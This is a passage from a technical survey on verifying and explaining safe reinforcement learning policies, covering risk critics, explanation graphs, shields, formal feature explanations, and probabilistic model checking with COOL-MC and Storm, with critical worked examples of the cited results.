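Training then adjusts the critic to reduce $\tfrac12\,(Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) - y_t)^2$. If a step has cost 0, the estimate for the next state is 0.3 and the discount is 0.9, the target $y_t$ is 0.27. If the step is a collision with cost 1 that ends the run, the target is 1. The estimates therefore spread backwards from collisions to the states that lead to them. The loss printed in *xSRL* leaves out both the cost and the discount, presumably by mistake, since a critic that returned zero everywhere would then have no error.

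*xSRL* calls the result a risk probability, but discounting can make it much lower than the true probability of a violation, as it did for the cart in the corridor. If the policy rarely crashes, the critic also has little to learn from, because few recorded transitions have a nonzero cost.

### What an average hides

To give a global explanation, *xSRL* labels each node of a CAPS graph with both estimates. It computes them by averaging the critic's values over the node's concrete states and the actions the policy might take in them. A reader can follow the edges to see where the agent's risk rises on its way to the goal.

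Suppose a node contains 19 states with a risk of 0 and one with a risk of 1. It shows the average, 0.05, as would a node of 20 states with a risk of 0.05 each. An engineer would want to treat the two nodes differently, because the policy is sure to fail in one state of the first, but a warning threshold of 0.1 flags neither. Averaging over actions lowers the number further. If the policy takes the fatal action only one time in ten in the bad state and is otherwise safe, the first node shows 0.005. Printing the highest risk next to the average would reveal the bad state, but a single overestimate by the critic would then raise a false alarm.

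CAPS graphs have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on about 100,000 samples to predict how likely the agent is to fail within a set number of steps. Each node in the graph shows the network's average prediction for that node's states.

xSRL also uses the risk values to choose where to attack the agent. An attacker makes it take harmful actions in high-risk parts of the graph, and a developer compares the graphs from before and during the attack. At an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. This measures how much damage wrong actions can do in those states. It does not show that the policy would choose them on its own.

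A developer can then patch the agent with a shield, which replaces the chosen action at run time with one from a separate safety policy whenever the critic's value for the chosen action exceeds a threshold. The new graph labels each edge as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that node. An edge can therefore be labeled "task decision" even if the safety policy chose the action in 40% of the node's states.

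*xSRL* reports a risk error below 33.5% "even under adversarial attacks", but its results support this for only one of the five agents tested. The error measures the typical difference between the explanation's estimates and the values from the agent's policy, relative to the size of those values. It was 33.2% for an agent patched with AdvExRL, 43.1% for the unpatched agent under attack, and up to 62.8% for the other three. The explanation graph matched the agent's actual action in at most 63.4% of steps, and in only about a third of steps for the patched agents. None of these figures compares the predicted risk with a count of real crashes, the comparison a safety engineer would most want.

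### Two meanings of risk

The risk critic estimates what will happen if the policy continues as it is. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the word for the danger that would remain if the agent behaved as safely as possible from now on. For a horizon of $h$ steps it defines

$$risk(s,h) = \min_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from } s),$$

$$risk(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a)(s')\; risk(s',h-1).$$

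The minimum ranges over every possible policy, so the trained policy doesn't appear in the formula.

The minimum risk can be far lower than the risk under the trained policy. Suppose a robot is one step from a staircase and could turn round safely, so the minimum risk is 0. If its trained policy drives forward and falls in nine runs out of ten, the risk under that policy is 0.9. Over the same horizon and without discounting, the minimum cannot exceed the risk under the policy. A high minimum therefore means that the risk is high under every policy, but a low minimum does not show whether the trained policy is safe. People need the minimum to decide whether there is still time to intervene, but they need the policy's own risk to judge a finished policy.

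### Explaining a shield

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a model checker computes the minimum risk for every state and action in a model of the environment. The results determine a shield, which in this case gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. The user chooses a threshold $\epsilon$, and an action counts as safe if its risk is at most $\epsilon$. Every state then belongs to one of four categories:

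- In a safe state, every available action is safe.
- In a critical state, some actions are safe and others are not.
- In a dangerous state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but no available action is safe. The shield permits only the least risky one.
- In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

A shield is normally a lookup table with thousands of entries, too large for anyone to read. The paper replaces it with small decision trees at three levels, and illustrates them with a vehicle at position 3 and an object at position 7. The Level 1 tree sorts all states into the four categories. It classifies this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A Level 2 tree covers only the states in one Level 1 leaf and gives the permitted actions. Here only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the user asks why the vehicle should not keep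 its current speed, Level 3 shows that it would reach position 5, where even braking leads to an unsafe state within two steps.

Level 3 is an execution tree, which the method builds as follows:

1. Fix a policy that takes the forbidden action in the current state and the least risky action everywhere else. This gives a Markov chain.
2. List the runs from the current state to an unsafe state, starting with the most probable.
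3. Stop once their total probability exceeds $\epsilon$.
4. Merge runs that begin in the same way, so that they share a trunk and branch where they differ.

The result is a counterexample made of several runs, like the 14 crashing runs of the cart. One test environment is Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, where every move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. With a threshold of 0.075, the shield forbids a step north from one position, and the execution tree shows runs into holes with a total probability of 0.08. Step 1 can inflate such totals because the policy takes the forbidden action again if the agent slips back to its starting position. Some of the probability may therefore come from repeating that action.

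The trees are much smaller than the shields they describe:

| Environment | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Level 1 nodes | Level 2 nodes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
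| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Much of the reduction comes simply from using trees. On the fixed-speed highways, a single tree is already about as small as the Level 1 tree, and splitting it into levels helps mainly when the car can change speed. Some trees are also much larger than the averages, such as one Level 2 tree with 81 nodes for the two-lane highway with variable speed. Even a binary tree with 57 nodes has 28 tests and 29 leaves, which is too much for a driver to study, though a patient engineer can.

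Small trees also depend on good predicates. The highway trees test quantities that a person has to think of, such as the distance that would remain if the car braked. The paper notes that adding one more predicate for special cases would shrink the largest tree drastically but would require more knowledge of the domain. On Frozen Lake, the trees grew when holes covered a fifth of the grid, because critical and dangerous states were harder to tell apart.

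These trees explain the shield, not the learned policy. Two policies behind the same shield get the same trees, even if one goes straight to the goal and the other stays near the holes. Where the shield permits three actions, the trees don't show which one the policy will choose. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes future work on explanations that focus on the states a trained policy visits often.

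Defining risk as a minimum also limits what the shield guarantees. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns the agent to where it was, and a harmless alternative is always available. The action's risk is 0.05, because the definition assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 0.075 therefore permits the action every time, and a policy that takes it 20 times crashes with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A threshold of zero prevents such crashes in the model, but they can still happen in the environment itself. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the shielded agent crashed a few times during training because the model was not fully accurate.

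### Proving which inputs forced an action

Another safety question is what in the situation made the network act as it did. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) answers it for single actions in discrete environments. Its algorithm searches outward from a state for the connected region where the policy keeps choosing the same action, and for the smallest changes to the state that make it choose another. Because the search is exact and doesn't use a surrogate model, the explanation has no fidelity gap.

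Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, give a proof instead of a region. Suppose a network $N$ takes action $a$ in a state with feature values $v_1, \dots, v_m$. A set of features $E$ is an explanation if fixing those features forces the action, whatever the other features are:

$$\forall x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in E\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = a.$$

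A program called a neural network verifier checks a candidate set by searching for an input that has the fixed values but leads to a different action. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the explanation is correct.

The set of all features is always an explanation, so the interesting explanations are small. An explanation is minimal if no feature can be removed from it, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. In one example by Bassan and colleagues, the input has three features, all equal to 1. Fixing the first two forces the output and neither can be removed, so they form a minimal explanation. Fixing only the third also forces the output, so the minimum explanation has one feature. A simple procedure for finding a minimal explanation starts with all the features, tries to remove each in turn, and keeps only those whose removal lets the action change. This takes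 one query per feature, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tried.

Finding the smallest set is much harder. A single verification query is already NP-complete, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest set is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general networks. Computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problems are harder than any problem in NP.

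Bassan and colleagues extended the definition from one decision to a run of $k$ steps. An explanation is now a set of features for each step, and these sets together force all $k$ actions, given the rules for how one state follows another. These rules can remove the need for many features. If a feature such as the position of the target never changes, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at every later one.

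The direct way to check such an explanation is to chain $k$ copies of the network into one large network, but the verifier's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Explaining each step separately is fast and still correct, but it ignores the links between steps and produces feature sets that are too large. Bassan and colleagues account for these links using only one copy of the network per query. They work forward through the run and hold all later states fixed while they remove features from the current step. No later action can then change unless the current one does, so the verifier has to check only the current action.

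The algorithm finds minimum explanations using contrastive examples, which are sets of features that can change an action when altered. Every explanation must fix at least one feature from each contrastive example, otherwise the action could change. The smallest set that includes a feature from every contrastive example is therefore a minimum explanation. The algorithm looks for contrastive examples at single steps, then traces each one backwards and discards it if the earlier steps couldn't produce the altered state.

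Bassan and colleagues tested these methods on GridWorld, where an agent with 8 input features moves through a grid. Runs had up to 14 steps, or 112 feature values. The forward method produced minimal explanations with 18 features on average in about a second, compared with 33 features and 304 seconds for the chained network. The backward method found minimum explanations with 7 features on average in 39 seconds. It finished 99.7% of cases, while the chained network finished only 29.8% within the time limit. They report similar results for TurtleBot, a robot that navigates by laser distance readings.

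A formal explanation of a run that ends in a collision identifies the readings that forced the actions leading to it, with a proof that the other readings couldn't have prevented those actions. It applies only to the run being explained and doesn't show how common such runs are. The proof also lets the other readings take any values the rules permit, including combinations the robot may never encounter, so the explanation can include more readings than are needed in practice.

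Later work has mostly not studied reinforcement learning. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) covers classifiers and lets the free features vary only within a set distance of their original values. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that compute a separate contribution for each feature and add them up. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports that in the simplest of these networks, the number of queries needed to find a smallest explanation grows only linearly. Few driving policies could take this form, because the right time to brake depends on speed and distance together.

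### Looking inside the network

Gross and Spieker look for the parts of a network that matter for a property. Storm verifies the property on the policy's induced chain and supplies the states that belong to the property. The researchers feed these states to the network, record each neuron's activation, and compute the correlation between every pair of neurons. They use the correlations as edge weights in a co-activation graph whose nodes are the neurons. PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, identifies neurons that correlate strongly with other important neurons. A second algorithm divides the graph into communities of neurons that correlate more with one another than with the rest.

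Gross and Spieker's main test was a taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They compared the states for completing one job with those for completing two, both of which the policy achieves with probability 1. For two jobs, the most important input features were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting the connections from these inputs lowered the probability of completing two jobs to 0.25, as one would expect if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random. For one job, the top features included the fuel level, and cutting them reduced the probability to zero.

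The cuts are better evidence than the rankings because they change the network, and a model checker measures the effect. But Gross and Spieker report cuts only for the top-ranked features. If cutting a low-ranked feature did as much damage, the ranking would have added nothing. The correlations are also based on only 12 states for one job and 206 for two. The first passenger's destination is always the same, so its neuron can vary across those 12 states only if some of them come after the drop-off. That hardly seems enough evidence to rank it among the most important features.

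Gross and Spieker also split the 206 states by how much the choice of action matters, measured by the gap between the network's highest and lowest action values. The most influential neurons were in different layers for the 22 critical states and the 184 others, but about 93% of the community structure was the same. The one-job and two-job graphs overlapped by about 97%. This much overlap is somewhat disappointing for safety, because no separate part of the network seems to handle the critical states. All the comparisons concern a policy that satisfies its property, and a comparison with states that lead to a violation might give different results.

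### What people did with the explanations

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS graphs on 163 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a single frame of Mountain Car with either a graph from one of three methods or no graph. Workers were first asked to find the node that matched the frame. Liu and colleagues then revealed the correct node and asked which action the car would take next.

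| Graph | Participants | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method, but the detailed results are 70% and 16%, which is still a large advantage. Without a graph, only one person in 33 predicted the action, far below the one in three expected from guessing, so the graph corrected a strong but mistaken intuition. Much of the advantage probably came from CAPS's English labels. The two competing graphs had none, and it is hard to match a picture to a node without knowing what the node stands for.

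In the second study, students could ask "what if" questions. They chose a situation and a different action for the agent to take there, then saw the expected number of steps and the failure probability. Liu and colleagues sent the tool to students at Wake Forest University and asked them to rate their confidence in understanding the agent at the beginning and end. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident, but the figures in the detailed results are lower, at 47.7% of 44 participants for Mountain Car and 29.4% of 51 for a simple grid task. Confidence fell for 18.2% and 19.6% respectively.

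These percentages make the tool look a little worse than it should, since many students chose the highest rating at the start and could not go higher. Of those who could, three quarters became more confident in both tasks. But students gave the first rating before they saw the graph, so the change combines the effects of the graph, the questions and the extra time on the task, and the study had no control group to separate them. When asked about the agent, almost all students gave its failure probability correctly, but that number was printed on the graph, so the question tested whether they could find it.

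*xSRL* reports a study of 270 participants in nine conditions, which combined three kinds of explanation with three methods of patching an agent. One group saw only the local risk and reward estimates, another saw a CAPS graph, and the third saw the xSRL graph with both. Everyone watched videos of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The agent succeeded without an attack, failed under attack, and succeeded under attack after a safety patch. Participants then predicted the agent's action in a high-risk state, gave its reason for that action, and judged whether it would reach the goal safely.

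For the unpatched agents, xSRL and CAPS both scored 60.37%, and the local estimates scored 48.14%. For the patched agents, xSRL scored 77.4%, CAPS 73.7% and the local estimates 68.88%. With 90 participants and three questions per explanation, xSRL's lead over CAPS on the patched agents amounts to ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. *xSRL* nevertheless treats its hypothesis that the combination works best as confirmed. The breakdown by patching method probably contains a misprint that makes the gap look larger. It lists CAPS at 40.2% for one agent, but the overall average would require about 67.8%.

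In the last task, which comes closest to a safety judgement, participants had to pick the safer of two agents, one patched and one not. Averaged over the three patching methods, 84% chose correctly with CAPS, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the local estimates. The graphs seem to have helped, but adding risk estimates to them did not. In one condition with local estimates, only 40% picked the safer agent, which is worse than chance. Because 52.6% in that condition reported high confidence, measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the poor result.

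In both CAPS studies and in the xSRL study, people predicted actions, read values from a graph, rated their confidence or compared agents whose failures they had already watched. Nobody had to find a violation that the researchers had not shown them. Admoni and colleagues' study of language model summaries measured preferences and recognition, and *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves a user study to future work. In small environments, researchers could directly test whether explanations help people find violations. A model checker could locate the violations of several policies in advance, and participants with and without an explanation could then search for them. The study would also need some safe policies, to count how often an explanation leads people to report a danger that isn't there.

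## Checking a policy against a known model of its environment

If engineers can write down a policy's environment as an MDP, they can compute the probability of a violation instead of judging the policy by a summary or a sample of its runs. *COOL-MC* (2022), by Gross, Jansen and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that connects trained networks to Storm. The user supplies the MDP, the network and a PCTL property. The MDP is usually a text file of commands in the PRISM language. For example, a command can specify that moving left from square 6 leads to square 5 with probability 1/3.

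COOL-MC needs only the action that the network chooses in a given state and doesn't analyse the network's weights, so it works the same way for networks of any depth or design. Methods that encode the network itself into a model checker are much more sensitive to its architecture.

### Building the chain one query at a time

COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. Put the initial state in the chain.
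2. Feed that state to the network and record the action it returns.
3. Look up the action in the MDP and add every state it can lead to, with the probability of each transition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every added state until no new state appears.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the property.

The chain includes only the actions that the policy chooses and the states that those actions can reach. In a taxi task like the one Gross and Spieker used for their co-activation graphs, the MDP has 8,576 states but the trained policy's chain has only 252. The search also stops at any state where the answer is already clear, such as a crash.

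The model and the network may represent a state differently. A medical model might identify its states only by number, while the network takes 47 measurements as input. An observation function $O$ therefore turns each state $s$ into the network's input, and the chain uses the action $\pi(O(s))$. If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in the study of language models that write weights. Storm's result applies to the network together with this rule, so a robot that handled unavailable actions differently would be following a different policy from the one checked.

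A simulator uses the same ingredients, but it picks one next state at random, while COOL-MC adds every possible next state. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that simulation-based checks are more flexible and scale better to nonlinear systems, but their conclusions depend on how well the samples cover the operating conditions.

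The difference matters most for rare events. For a bridge maintenance policy described below, Storm took less than a minute to compute a probability of about 1.2 in a million that the policy would use up its budget. That would happen in about one in 850,000 simulated runs. At this scale, Storm's numerical error matters. Volk and colleagues give its default precision as $10^{-6}$, and when they loosened it to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their board game fell from 0.63 to 0.58. If the default is a limit on the absolute error, the error could be almost as large as the budget figure itself, so the figure shows only that running out is extremely unlikely.

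### Policies that choose at random

Many trained policies assign a probability to each action and then sample one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated such a policy as if it always took its most likely action. This is correct if the deployed agent does the same, but if it samples, the check can miss a failure.

Suppose a cart's policy chooses "straight" with probability 0.95 and "left" with probability 0.05 at every step. Going straight reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the cart where it was. Going left always causes a crash. If COOL-MC follows only the most likely action, the chain contains the corridor and the goal, and the probability of a crash is 0. Including both actions adds the crash as a third state. At each step the cart now crashes with probability 0.05 and reaches the goal with probability $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$, so

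$$P(\Diamond\, \mathit{crash}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.095} \approx 0.34.$$

The cart crashes in about a third of its runs, even though its most likely action is always safe. The shortcut can also overstate the danger. If the policy chose "left" with probability 0.6, the shortcut would give a crash probability of 1, while the true probability would be about 0.94.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, removed the shortcut. They add every action that has a positive probability and then weight its transitions by that probability. If "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2 and the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, this contributes 0.06 to the transition from A to B. They compared both methods on trained policies:

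| Environment and property | Most likely action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road safely | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while dodging falling objects. The jump in probability from 0 to 1 is a real failure of the shortcut, but it may exaggerate the danger. The property has no time limit, and even a tiny risk at each step becomes a certainty over an endless climb. A property with a time limit would show how many steps it takes for the risk to become high.

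Including every action also removes much of the benefit of querying the policy. Networks that output probabilities usually give every action a nonzero probability, so the policy can reach almost any state. In all three environments, the chain had as many states as the full MDP. For Avoidance, including every action increased the computation time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes and gave the same answer. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* applies the same kind of check to policies computed by quantum circuits and includes the hardware noise in the model.

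### From games to patients and bridges

Gross and colleagues ran the 2022 experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. These are some of their results:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 | Fall into water: 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | Run out of fuel: 0 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 40 | 0.5 | Blackout within 1,000 steps: 0.02 |
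| Stock Market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.3 | Bankruptcy: 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 | Game ends within 15 steps: 0.23 |
| Collision, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | Expected steps to a collision: 471 |
| Collision, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | Check failed |

On the 10×10 grid, the chain has nearly as many states as the MDP but only about a quarter of the MDP's 119 million transitions. Because of this reduction, Storm could check the chain, although the full MDP exceeded the laptop's memory.

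A good policy can still have a high probability of failure. In this version of Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid, the agent moves as intended only a third of the time, and Gross reports that even the best policy reaches the goal with a probability of 0.822. The trained policy falls into a hole with a probability of 0.18, which is about the risk any policy has to take to reach the goal that often. The agent falls only from square 6, while moving left. That square lies between two holes, and every action there carries at least a one-in-three risk of falling into one, so the policy's choice is as good as any.

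Later work applied the method to models of more serious problems. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, with 716 patient states and 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated that the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst policy to 0.875 under the best, and the trained policy achieves 0.875.

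That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy began by imitating the optimal policy that Storm had computed from the same model, and a shield replaced every suboptimal action during further training. Another check found that the previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross therefore warns that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which the survival probability does not reveal.

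In another paper titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that maintains three bridges on a shared budget for 20 years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds. Under this policy, a bridge fails with probability 3.55%, and at least one falls into poor condition with probability 36.2%.

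Gross calls the failure probability slightly above the theoretical minimum, which is zero. That seems generous, since a bridge fails in about one run in 28 under the trained policy. The minimum probability of a bridge reaching poor condition is also zero, so some policy could keep every bridge out of that condition in this model.

### Language models as policies and as authors

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) replaced the trained network with a language model. For each state, one program writes a prompt and another extracts an action from the model's reply, using a default if it finds none. The verification result applies to the model and both programs together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy that needs its own check. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply.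 The check therefore doesn't cover the other replies a language model can give to the same prompt in ordinary use.

They tested five small open models. On Frozen Lake, four of them fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a trained network. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0. But its chain has only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so its policy, like the robot that never moves, is safe but can never reach the goal. An agent that kept pushing against the top edge of the grid would produce a chain like this.

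One small reasoning model was also slow, taking more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and exceeding the five-hour limit on the stock market task.

A language model can instead write a small network once, after which queries are fast. In the November 2026 study of this approach by Gross, the language model receives the PRISM model, the property, a short description and the shape of the network. It then writes all the weights as numbers, without any training. This is possible because small networks can express rules exactly. With $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a whole-number feature $f$ and a threshold $c$,

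$$\mathrm{relu}(f - c + 1) - \mathrm{relu}(f - c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \ge c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test "is there at least 4 fuel?" gives $0 - 0 = 0$ for a fuel level of 3 and $3 - 2 = 1$ for a level of 6. Each test uses two neurons, and later neurons combine the tests into rules.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote 18 networks for three environments, and all 18 reached the optimal probability before any correction. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, but their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the property. Accuracy, measured as agreement with a list of optimal actions, counts every state equally, including those the policy never visits. Low accuracy can therefore be as misleading as the high accuracy of the network mentioned earlier that violated its fuel requirement.

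All six taxi networks complete two jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked them on a model with three jobs, where four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job model ends when the second job is done, so it doesn't contain the states where those two networks fail. All the networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The language models may also have seen these public benchmarks during training.

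Most language model agents work in settings for which nobody has written an MDP, such as a company's computer systems. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study within its scope that checks such agents' plans against PCTL properties in this way.

### When the model differs from reality

Storm's result applies only to the policy's behavior in the PRISM model. COOL-MC allows users to train a policy in one simulated environment and check it in a separate PRISM model, and it assumes no formal relation between the two. If the PRISM model of a frozen lake understates how slippery the ice is, Storm's result can be correct for that model but may not hold in the simulated environment.

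Small errors in the model's probabilities can have large effects over a long run. If the cart from the first worked example crashes with probability 0.03 per step instead of 0.02, its probability of ever crashing rises from 0.20 to 0.27. One remedy is to give each uncertain probability a range, as Volk and colleagues did for the die in their board game, and let Storm compute the worst case. But a range can't make up for an event missing from the model, such as an obstacle nobody thought to include.

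Gross acknowledges that the bridge model uses artificial deterioration rates and advises caution with the absolute figures. The sepsis model reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012, and its creators say it should not guide medical practice. The 3.55% and 0.875 figures therefore illustrate the method but are not evidence about real bridges or patients.

The bridge model stops after 20 years, so a policy is not penalized for neglecting maintenance just before the end. To test whether this affected the policy, Gross altered the year given to the network so that it always fell within the last four years. The probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%. This suggests that the policy does cut back on maintenance near the end, which would make a real bridge more likely to fail after year 20.

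#### What the sensors miss

The bridge model also assumes that inspectors' ratings are correct. Gross reasonably replies that modelling their errors would require precision estimates and long monitoring records, which rarely exist. But trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component, so the ratings may still be inaccurate.

The probability of failure barely changed when the network received the condition of the first bridge in three broad bands instead of ten grades. This is encouraging, but the test only made the rating less precise. It doesn't cover wrong ratings, such as when an inspector rates a badly damaged bridge as good.

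COOL-MC has a stronger test for imprecise sensors. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, COOL-MC allows every action that the network would choose at any of them. This gives an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probability of running out of fuel. The true probability lies between them, whichever of the three levels the gauge shows. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were further apart when they grouped more fuel levels together.

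The calculation is simpler if the sensor's error probabilities are known, because averaging over the possible readings, as over random actions, still gives a Markov chain. Volk and colleagues note that verification with hidden states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, but that result concerns verification over all possible policies, including those that remember past observations. It doesn't rule out checking one fixed policy that reacts only to the current reading.

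Policies with memory are harder to check, and COOL-MC doesn't support them directly. In the sepsis paper, Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state, which increases the number of states. Recurrent networks carry internal values from one step to the next, and Marzari and colleagues describe verifying these networks as an open problem. A finite abstraction of the internal values grows exponentially with the number of values. It can also include combinations that no real history would produce, which leads to spurious counterexamples.

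#### Continuous quantities

COOL-MC requires a finite set of states and actions, so users must divide quantities such as speed or drug dose into steps. In the sepsis model, each state stands for a cluster of patients, and the network receives the cluster's average measurements. Storm's result therefore depends on the network's choices at 716 points. A real patient's measurements will usually fall between these points, where the network might choose a different dose that the check did not examine.

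Smaller clusters would reduce these gaps but create more states, so each transition probability would be estimated from fewer of the 17,000 records and be less reliable. Gross concedes that clustering loses clinical detail and that a policy verified on this model may not transfer to real treatment.

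## What a check on a graph built from recorded runs can show

The sepsis and bridge models needed a transition probability for every action a policy might choose. Engineers often have much less, such as only recordings of one finished policy at work. Le and colleagues build a CAPS graph from such recordings and give it to Storm. They don't need a PRISM file because, as Volk and colleagues explain, Storm also accepts a model that another program has written out explicitly. But the graph may behave differently from the policy.

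### From recordings to a verdict

Each record contains a state, the action, the next state, the reward, the safety costs and a note of whether the run ended. Le and colleagues turn the records into a verdict as follows:

1. Build a CAPS graph from the records.
2. Attach a risk critic's estimate to every node, as in xSRL.
3. Label a node "unsafe" if its estimate exceeds a threshold.
4. Ask Storm whether the graph satisfies a PCTL property, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the agent reaches the goal within $T$ steps without entering an unsafe node on the way".

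If the graph violates the property, the check returns a counterexample, which is a path that leads to an unsafe node. The nodes have names such as "At the start" and "Very close to risk area", so the path is far easier to read than a list of coordinates.

In step 3 the label "unsafe" marks a prediction, whereas in Gross's models it marks an event, such as a collision. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 10% of runs reach a node from which 60% go on to crash. The true probability of a crash is then 0.06, but Storm computes the probability of reaching the node, which is 0.1. With a bound of 0.08, it reports a violation that doesn't exist. Storm can also miss a real violation, because a node's average can hide a fatal state, as it did in the xSRL graphs.

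The critic's estimates are also hard to interpret as probabilities. In one published graph, the start and the goal both have a risk of −0.5, although the paper defines safety costs as non-negative.

Le and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Navigation2 and Maze, an agent moves through a continuous space toward a goal and must avoid obstacles or walls. In Dosing, the agent chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient over 24 hours, with a glucose reading every 10 minutes, and should keep glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL.

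### A violation the policy cannot commit

A violation in the graph doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe. Le and colleagues write that if Storm finds one, "we conclude with certainty that the policy is unsafe," but a small example shows why this doesn't follow.

A policy can start in state $a$ or state $b$. From $a$ it always moves to $x$ and then to the goal. From $b$ it always moves to $y$ and then crashes. The clustering puts $x$ and $y$ in one node, $m$. Of 100 recorded runs, 90 began at $a$ and 10 at $b$, so 90 of the 100 transitions out of $m$ lead to the goal and 10 lead to a crash. The graph therefore gives a crash probability of 0.1 from either start:

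| Start | True crash probability | In the graph | Verdict with a bound of 0.05 | Verdict with a bound of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0.1 | violated (wrong) | satisfied (correct) |
| $b$ | 1 | 0.1 | violated (correct) | satisfied (wrong) |

With the stricter bound, Storm reports a start as unsafe even though the policy never crashes from it. Its counterexample is the path from $a$ through $m$ to the crash, which joins the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another. Each edge was recorded, but the policy can never follow the whole path. With the looser bound, Storm reports a start as safe even though the policy always crashes from it.

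Storm computes the right answer for the chain it receives, but whether that answer holds for the policy depends on the graph. An "unsafe" verdict is certain only if the policy can follow the paths in the counterexample with at least the total probability that the graph gives them. For a "safe" verdict to be certain, the graph must be an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the policy. Le and colleagues assume something close to this in a theorem about the completeness of their whole method, but they don't prove it for CAPS graphs. The assumption also doesn't support the claim that an "unsafe" verdict is certain, because an over-approximation may contain behaviours that the policy lacks, and any of these can produce a spurious counterexample.

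### What Storm adds to a count of crashes

For some questions, checking the graph gives the same answer as counting crashes in the recordings. If every run is recorded until it crashes or reaches the goal, the runs leave each intermediate node exactly as often as they start in it or enter it. Edge probabilities based on these counts preserve this balance, so the graph's probability of ever crashing, averaged over the recorded starts, equals the share of recorded runs that crashed. In the example, both are 0.1, however badly the clustering mixes the states.

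This average is correct for new runs only if they start from $a$ and $b$ in the same proportions as the recorded runs did. If half of the new runs start from $b$, half of them will crash.

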